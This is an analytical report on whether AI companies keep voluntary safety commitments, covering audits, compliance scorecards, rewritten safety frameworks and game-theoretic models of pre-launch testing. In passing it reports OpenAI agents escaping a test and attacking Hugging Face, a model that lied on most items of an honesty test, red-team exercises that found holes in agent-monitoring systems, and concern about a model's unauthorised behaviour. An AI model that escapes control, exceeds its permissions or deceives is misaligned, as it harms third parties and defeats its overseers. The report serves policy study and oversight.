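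Access was limited in both cases too. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't search its systems themselves and had to request each dataset, which is difficult without knowing what exists. They also couldn't query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would do the same thing again.

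Two other METR exercises were closer to what the accord requires. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and METR published the results in March. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. This kind of test shows directly whether a monitoring system raises an alarm when it should. OpenAI has since said it fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. An audit should include a return visit, because a company can honestly believe it has fixed something when it hasn't.

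Auditors also have to be competent, which includes being able to keep secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask how good an auditor's security is before giving it the records of an unreleased model.

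METR took no payment from either company, though it accepted free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. It has other funding, with commitments of around $71 million raised in six months, but it still depends on companies for access. To its credit, METR acknowledged in the August report that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions.

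A paid auditor that upsets the company could lose its fee as well as its access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on AI companies, includes an appendix on the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors, and on the alternatives. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, with an outside body choosing the auditor for each. An auditor that upset one company could then still get work from the others.

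Individual reviewers can also lack independence. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been discussing a job there, and received an offer but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict check that person's work. The accord's auditors will probably face the same difficulty, because AI companies often want to hire the people best able to examine them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI had removed little of importance beyond what the report marked, while Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. A reasonable rule would let a company remove technical details but never hide the auditor's conclusion or the fact that something is missing. It also helps if the auditor sees everything before the company redacts it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both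 redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what Anthropic knew with what it planned to publish.

Finally, auditors need a common standard, or one might approve controls that another would fail. Accountants distinguish "limited assurance", where they have found nothing wrong in a fairly light check, from "reasonable assurance", where they have done enough detailed work to be satisfied that the accounts are right. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels. If the accord's signatories adopted such a scale, a company could no longer present a two-day check as equal to a six-month investigation.

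It isn't yet clear whom the six signatories will hire by 31 December. METR is an obvious candidate because it has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. But it refuses payment for such assessments, which fits the accord's wording that companies "partner" with an auditor better than the December statement's wording that they "hire" one. A large accounting firm is used to charging fees and checking whether staff follow procedures, but would probably know less about how an AI agent might get around a monitoring system. A company that wanted a serious audit could appoint an accounting firm and have a group like METR attack its controls.

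## Have companies kept their earlier promises?

It is too early to judge how signatories of the White House accord will behave, because its first deadline is 31 December 2026. Their older promises are better evidence, because companies have had more than three years to carry out the White House commitments of 2023, and the deadline for the Seoul commitments passed in February 2025. Most large developers have published what they said they would, though some published late or left a lot out. They have done worse on promises that cost money or could delay a product.

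### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that joined the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Three indicators cover the promise to test: whether the company tests its models itself, whether outsiders test them too, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

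The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
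| Report which uses a model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, but it would have done that anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of testing for all the listed risks. They were also the only two to score for sharing information with governments, because they had signed testing agreements with the US centre.

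Companies scored highest, 92% on average, on the commitment to mark AI-generated pictures and sound so that people can recognise them. That average overstates how well they did, because half of the companies made no models that generate pictures or sound, and most of them got full marks for having nothing to label. The other eight companies averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

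Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores average about 17%.) The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws, and eight companies scored zero on it.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that carried out 24 of the 30 promises but published evidence for only 12 would score 40%, the same as a company that carried out 12 and published evidence for all of them. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, so the low score for security may partly reflect secrecy. Secrecy doesn't explain the low score on rewards as well, because companies need to publicize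 a reward to attract many reports.

The scores can also be too generous. The researchers relied on the companies' own documents, so a company could earn points for describing a practice that its staff ignored. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation.

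### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. By March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined later. So at most ten of the original sixteen met the deadline, or nine if xAI's draft is not counted.

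The companies that missed it had little success in catching up. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve frameworks, and the twenty companies that had joined by then stood as follows:

| | Original signatories | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
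| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing practices without explaining how it would manage severe risks. Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

METR's list records whether a document exists, and METR does not endorse the contents. In February 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' promises, checked for every component of the Seoul promise. It concluded that most of the signatories had fallen short, including Meta, which had published a framework, according to its press release (EIN Presswire, 2025). The companies had agreed in Seoul to a framework "focused on severe risks", but Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks give more attention to the risks of particular uses.

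xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the company published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what happened next. The new framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, argues that a coding agent is arguably more dangerous than a chatbot if it escapes control. She is probably right, since an agent can act on a lie.

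By mid-2026, at least two of the original signatories had still not published a full framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had published none, and it recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

### Grades for safety

The Index covers more than promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators for nine companies. It used public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Three columns below show each company's overall grade and its grades in the two areas most closely related to the commitments.

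| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Joined the Seoul commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Yes |

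A low grade does not always mean a broken promise. DeepSeek, for example, never made the Seoul promise. The grades also depend partly on the institute's own views about what companies should do. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. But the risk assessment grades are useful here because the experts looked at the tests companies had carried out, rather than those they had promised. Among the seven Seoul signatories, those grades range from C+ to F, so signing was not enough to ensure good testing.

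### Promises that companies rewrote

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some commitments had already become weaker before 2026, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria each. Axios reported the Index's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

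Rewriting a framework does not necessarily break the Seoul commitments. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future" if the company publicly explains the change and the reasons for it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. When Anthropic removed its automatic stop in February, it published the new version and gave its reasons. A scorecard that counted only breaches would not record this change, even though it removed the most important protection in the 2023 version.

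Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for removing the stop. In remarks quoted by Gallagher, he said the old policy had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities in question. If a test result would force a company to halt work worth billions of dollars, the people interpreting that result have a strong reason to find it inconclusive. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

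Firmer promises may make testing less honest if a failed test has severe consequences for the company and the company judges its own results. The better remedy is probably to have someone else interpret the results. Removing the consequences would relieve the pressure on testers, but it would also remove much of the reason for testing, since a test with no consequences protects nobody.

### Google and the timing of its reports

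Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world, on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until mid-April, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available.

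That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by UK AISI.

Nobody showed that Google had failed to test the model. The dispute was about when it had to report the results, and neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline. Google could therefore argue that it had kept to their wording. But calling the model "experimental" is a weak defence, because the public could already use it and any danger would have begun with its release on 25 March. For three weeks, users and outside experts could not see what Google's tests had found.

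A similar dispute in February 2026 came closer to an accusation that Google had skipped tests. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and more than doubling a score seems to qualify.

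The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also done further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

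Her inference is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. A model can also score much higher on a reasoning test by spending longer on each question. If Google's second answer is accurate, the company did run tests, but outsiders cannot tell whether these were the full evaluations its framework calls for or a brief check before launch. Google could have settled this by publishing the results with the update.

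### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI also faced an accusation in September 2026. Four months earlier, it had published a Frontier Governance Framework, which promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would then place the model in one of three tiers for each risk and apply safeguards to match the tier.

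*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for any of its next major releases, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, which made the complaint, objected most strongly to the missing assessment of loss of control. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

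OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with California's law, which since January has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had published evaluations under the older framework and put Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks, which answers part of the complaint. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not cover loss of control, so OpenAI could not rely on it to meet that part of its promise.

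OpenAI may have assigned the tiers but kept them private, which would be a smaller failing than skipping the assessment. Its reply, as reported, does not show which happened.

The two sides had already argued over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model to reach the "High" category for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this should have triggered special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It believed this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

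OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the report it released with the model, when the rule was already an obstacle to a launch. A company may honestly discover that its own rule is badly worded, but correcting the wording earlier would have been more convincing.

A New York Times investigation in late September (partly republished in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the Hugging Face break-in to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

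An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its research.

OpenAI was running the tests it had promised in 2023, and the employees did not complain that it had skipped any. The tests themselves became dangerous because OpenAI did not watch the models closely enough. Wang and colleagues score companies on whether they test their models, so OpenAI would have earned its point for testing even while its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

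### The chemical industry's experience

Other industries have made similar promises, and researchers have had longer to study the results. In the late 1980s the main association of American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety principles. The industry was trying to recover public trust after a 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt the programme, but in its early years no outsider checked whether they followed it, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

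Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether it worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a public register in which American factories must by law report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the releases by toxicity, because some chemicals are much more harmful than others. They followed members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, comparing each factory's pollution with what they would expect from a factory of its size and industry.

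They found no evidence that the programme had sped up improvement among its members, who improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need of a good reputation.

This study is especially useful because it compares members with non-members. For example, a member that cut its pollution from 100 tonnes to 80 over several years could truthfully announce a 20% reduction and credit Responsible Care. But if similar factories outside the programme went from 100 tonnes to 70 in the same period, the member reduced its pollution less than companies that had promised nothing.

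Nobody can yet do such a study for AI. Chemical companies had to report their pollution in a common form whether or not they had joined, whereas AI companies choose most of what they disclose about their tests. Almost all the leading American developers have also signed at least one commitment, which leaves hardly any companies to compare them with. Factories pollute every year, but the worst harms AI companies promise to prevent may be rare or may never have happened, so a few years without them would prove little.

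The pattern of joining also looks different in AI, where the better performers seem to have joined first. In Wang and colleagues' study, the first companies to join the White House commitments, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined that September. The comparison covers only signatories, and the scores measure what companies published rather than how safe they were.

Responsible Care shows that companies can adopt sensible principles, report progress and still do no better than companies outside the programme. This is a reason to read the AI record cautiously, but it doesn't predict what that record will be. The chemical association later required its members to get certification from outside auditors. The White House accord includes outside auditors from the start, which is an improvement if they do more than confirm that a company has the right documents.

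### Which promises companies keep

Companies tend to keep a promise when it demands little of them and anyone can check whether they kept it. Reporting what a model can do meets both conditions, as does publishing a safety framework by a fixed date, which most of the original Seoul signatories did within a month or so of the deadline. Companies are less reliable when a promise has no date, as with Google's late model card, or when they can decide for themselves whether it applies, as xAI and OpenAI did. A promise to stop development demands the most of them, and leading companies have tended to rewrite it before they had to act on it.

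It is harder to tell whether the promises changed anything, because the most careful companies were often already doing what they promised. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks by the summit. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the White House commitments fitted the first signatories' existing practices better than those of later signatories.

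The Seoul deadline probably influenced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which all published their first frameworks in February 2025. Without it, they might have published later or not at all. It seems to have had no such effect on Mistral or Inflection. Since then, it has become harder to tell whether companies publish frameworks because of their promises or because of the law, as rules in California and the European Union now also push developers to publish them.

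The best evidence that a promise changed a company's conduct would be an expensive decision the company would not otherwise have made. OpenAI made an expensive decision on 28 September 2026, when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers were worried about security. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

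The delay is the kind of restraint the Seoul commitments were meant to produce. But it came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so OpenAI might have held the model back even without the commitments.

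## Which companies take part in which initiatives, and why?

The leading developers have made different promises. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call.

### Who signed what

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists who signed the accord with President Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The December list of signatories replaces xAI with SpaceX, which now owns it.

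According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the Canadian government lists ten companies as signatories of the Paris Call: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed, as did the non-profits LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. The number of companies overstates the support, because several of them don't compete at the frontier and a promise about frontier models requires very little of them. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is known for image generators.

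The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with its AI Act. Companies can sign all or some of its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The table shows which companies had signed as of August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

| Company | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles | US government testing | Seoul commitments | EU Code (August 2025) |
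|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Took part | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Took part | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Not signed | Took part | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Not signed | Unknown | In talks in June 2026, outcome unknown | Signed | Declined |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Signed | Not signed | Unknown | Signed | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only |
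| Microsoft | Took part | Signed | Took part | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Took part | Not signed | Took part | Unknown | Signed | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not signed | Took part | Unknown | Signed later | Not signed |
| Mistral | Not signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Signed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not signed | Not signed | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Unknown | Tested without an agreement | Not signed | Not signed |
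| Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed | Unknown | Unknown | Not signed | Not signed |
| *Source* | Rugaber and colleagues | Anadolu Ajansı | Ditchley Foundation | Stanciuc | UK government, METR | European Commission |

"Took part" means a company's people attended or contributed without signing. "Declined" means the company publicly refused. "Not signed" means only that the company isn't on the list of signatories, whether or not anyone asked it to sign. All six companies that signed the accord are American, so the organisers probably never asked Mistral or the Chinese developers.

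The Seoul commitments have the widest support, with all nine American and French companies in the table and one of the three Chinese ones. Each of the 2026 texts has fewer supporters, although it commits companies to less on the hardest point, holding back a dangerous model.

### Google, Meta and the Paris Call

Google's and Meta's reasons for staying out of the Paris Call are unclear, so outsiders have to infer them from what the companies did elsewhere. The American government's refusal to sign doesn't explain much, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are also American and they joined.

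Meta's absence is consistent with its refusal to sign the EU Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued then that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Paris text published by the Élysée describes a consensus on "the need for a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". A company that thinks Europe regulates AI too heavily might not want to endorse that statement, even though it is not binding.

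Google's absence from the Paris Call is harder to explain. Google signed the EU Code, which is more detailed than the Call, so it can't object to European oversight in general. When it signed the Code, it complained that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. That worry is a weak explanation for not signing the Call, which plans to publish evaluation findings in a standard format but exempts sensitive ones. Google's lawyers may have wanted more time. The Call is still open to new signatories, and if Google joins in the next few months, its absence in November will have meant little.

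### Microsoft, Amazon and the accord

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The accord came together quickly. It began with a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Stan adds that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner, which was for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft in advance, while Huang tried to win over the other executives. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the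 text.

Microsoft and Amazon therefore had about a week at most to consider a text that a competitor had written. As large companies, they may have wanted longer before promising to hire an auditor and set up a board committee, although Google signed, and it is just as large and competes with Meta more directly. Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so he may not have been in a position to commit the company. These are guesses, because neither company's reasons are known.

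Microsoft, at least, is unlikely to have stayed out of the accord because it objects to outside scrutiny. It has a testing agreement with the US government, and six weeks after the lunch it signed the Paris Call, which has a stronger commitment to publishing results than the accord does. Whatever their reasons for staying out, Microsoft and Amazon don't have to meet the accord's deadlines, including the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor.

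Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to". An accord with that aim tends to ask little of companies, since one demanding clause could lose a signature. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Even so, two of the biggest companies present didn't sign.

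### Meta and government testing

Meta formed its position on government testing in May 2026, when the White House was preparing the executive order on testing frontier models. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that the plan collapsed hours before Trump was due to sign. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a dismissive name for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe).

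Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, played a key role in lobbying against Trump's AI executive order, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) relays a Politico report that Musk also opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it. The order Trump eventually signed gave the government less time with a model than the May draft had, possibly partly because of the lobbying.

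Musk opposed the presidential programme even though xAI had agreed to government testing about two weeks earlier. He may have been willing to accept an agreement that xAI could leave, but not a programme that could later become compulsory. OpenAI had an incentive to support an order because it had been giving the government access since 2024. An order would have required little change from it while putting pressure on rivals that had not given access. Both explanations are inferences.

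By late June Meta was the only major American developer without a testing agreement. The administration had been pressing it by email, according to a New York Times report described in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) describes the talks between Meta's policy staff and the Commerce Department as tense. Meta was friendlier in public, saying "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (Hale, 2026, *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*).

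It is unclear whether Meta ever signed. The lack of an announcement proves little, because the testing centre took down its announcement of the May agreements within days. Three months after the emails, Zuckerberg drafted an accord under which each company chooses its own auditor and government testers have no role. The most likely explanation is that Meta prefers a checker it can choose, which would also fit its refusal to sign the EU Code. But the accord doesn't prevent Meta from also working with government testers, and Meta may now be doing so.

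### What a company gains and loses by joining

Access to the government is a strong reason to sign an accord at the White House. Rugaber and colleagues report that Huang and Musk sat on either side of Trump at the lunch, and that the executives also discussed local opposition to the data centres their companies need to build. Nvidia's foreign sales depend on American export rules. After the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, every developer also had reason to stay on good terms with officials who could restrict its next launch. None of the six has given this as its motive, but it would help explain why Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed and promoted a text about training models.

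Reputation probably matters more for the Dumfries House Principles, which offer companies no regulatory benefits. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that an invitation to Buckingham Palace has a certain cachet. He also thought it helped that Britain is neither the United States nor China. Companies that attend get good publicity without having to test anything, so they have little reason to refuse.

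When a text does require testing, the main cost is usually delay. Suppose a company assigns 20 specialists, each costing $500,000 a year, to a month of tests. The tests cost about $830,000. If the new model would have earned $10 million a day, a twelve-day delay like GPT-5.6's would cost $120 million, nearly 150 times as much. A company could therefore give its testers ample staff and computing power and still resist giving them another week.

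Outside testing can also expose trade secrets. A tester may learn what an unreleased model can do, when it will launch and how its safeguards work, all of which rivals would like to know. A small company may worry about this more than a large one, because its main advantage may be a single new technique.

Liability could make a company more or less willing to be audited. If somebody sues over an accident, an audit could help the company's defence by showing that it followed accepted practice, or it could be the best evidence against the company if it shows that managers knew about a fault and launched anyway. A company with good controls has more to gain from such records than a company with bad ones, so refusing an audit may be a weak sign of bad controls.

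Finally, a company may sign because it expects a law. The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress does so, the companies that wrote the steps will already comply. Congress may instead decide that the accord has made a law unnecessary. Zuckerberg's company could benefit either way, and he first discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House, who strongly influences which bills the House considers. This doesn't show that he meant to forestall a law. He called the accord a start, and a company can sincerely want a good standard while hoping that the standard suits it.

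### Two companies deciding whether to test

How a company weighs these reasons depends partly on what its rivals do. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to test a new model before launching it. If they launch together, each earns $60 million. Testing costs $10 million and takes time, so if only one company tests, the other launches first and earns $90 million, while the company that tested earns $30 million. Each untested model also costs both companies an average of $15 million each, because it might cause an accident that frightens away their customers.

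If both test, each gets 60 − 10 = $50 million. If both skip, each gets 60 − 15 − 15 = $30 million. If A skips and B tests, A gets 90 − 15 = $75 million and B gets 30 − 10 − 15 = $5 million.

| Payoffs in $ million | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 5, B 75 |
| **A skips** | A 75, B 5 | A 30, B 30 |

If B tests, A earns 75 by skipping and 50 by testing. If B skips, A earns 30 by skipping and 5 by testing. So A earns more by skipping whether or not B tests, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and earn 30, although both would have earned 50 by testing.

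Now suppose that hospitals and banks would buy these models too, but only if both companies had tested theirs. Their business is worth an extra $40 million to each company. Only one square of the table changes:

| Payoffs in $ million | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 90, B 90 | A 5, B 75 |
| **A skips** | A 75, B 5 | A 30, B 30 |

A should now test if it is sure that B will, because 90 is more than 75, but it should still skip if it is sure that B will skip. This is an assurance game, in which each company wants to test as long as it trusts the other to test.

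The numbers also show how much trust A needs. Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will test. A's expected earnings are:

- from testing: 90*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 85*q*
- from skipping: 75*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 45*q*

Testing is better when 40*q* is more than 25, so when *q* is above 62.5%. If A thinks B is as likely to skip as to test, it expects 47.5 from testing and 52.5 from skipping, so it skips. B reasons the same way, and both lose the hospitals even though neither wanted to cheat.

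Verification solves this problem. Suppose an auditor whom both companies trust confirms that B's tests are under way, raising A's confidence to 95%. A now expects about 86 from testing and 73 from skipping, so it tests. This works even though the auditor has no power to punish anybody, but the auditor does have to tell A what it found. Nothing in the White House accord requires a company to share its auditors' findings with its rivals. Trump said that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but they can't do this very well if they never see each other's audits.

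In the prisoner's dilemma, verification alone won't get A to test, because A earns $25 million more by skipping even if it knows for certain that B is testing. To change that, the penalty for skipping has to cost A more than $25 million on average. If an auditor catches only half of all skipped tests, each penalty has to exceed $50 million.

Companies that compete over many launches can sometimes penalize each other for skipping tests. B could warn A that if A skips a test once, B will skip every test from then on. A would gain 25 on this launch and lose 20 on each later one, so it would lose overall by cheating if it expected the rivalry to last for several more launches. B would have to find out that A had cheated, so verification is useful here too. But the threat weakens if A believes, as some people in the industry do, that the first company to build a much more capable model will stay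 ahead for good, because A would then care little about what B did afterwards.

Nobody knows which of the two games is closer to the real situation, and the companies' signatures don't help us tell. In both games, the companies earn more when both test than when both skip testing, so they would gladly sign a joint promise to test. Amodei's call for slower AI development would also make sense in either game. Better evidence would be a company that tested thoroughly after learning that a rival had not. It would lose money by doing so in both games, so it would have to care about safety for reasons other than profit, as some of these companies' leaders and staff surely do.

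### Could one test count several times?

A developer that has joined four or five initiatives could end up running much the same hacking test for each one. Repeating a test has some value, because a second team may notice what the first one missed. But testers and time before a launch are scarce, so duplicate hacking tests leave less of both for testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

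Suppose an outside laboratory tests an unreleased model's hacking skills thoroughly. This one test could count towards most of the initiatives, but it would not fully satisfy any of them:

| Initiative | Would the test count? | What the company would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes, as part of the risk assessment | Compare the result with the threshold in its own safety framework |
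| Paris Call | Yes, as independent evaluation | Publish the findings that aren't sensitive |
| EU Code | Probably | Include it in a wider risk report to the EU's AI Office |
| US government testing | Only as background, unless officials accept it | Give the officials access to the model |
| White House accord | Only towards monitoring the model's capabilities | Have an auditor examine the controls and report to the board |

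The Dumfries House Principles require no particular test, so the company would have nothing to add for them.

Mutual recognition would go further, with each government accepting the other's test results as if it had done the testing itself. Britain and the United States have come closest. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so each developer could deal with both governments through one exercise.

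Such cooperation has probably become harder. The American process for measuring hacking ability is classified, and a foreign government can't easily rely on a score without knowing what the test was. It also has to trust the tester. CAISSI is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026), but it reports informally to the White House. A British or French official who knew this might hesitate to accept a favourable result, even if the tests were excellent.

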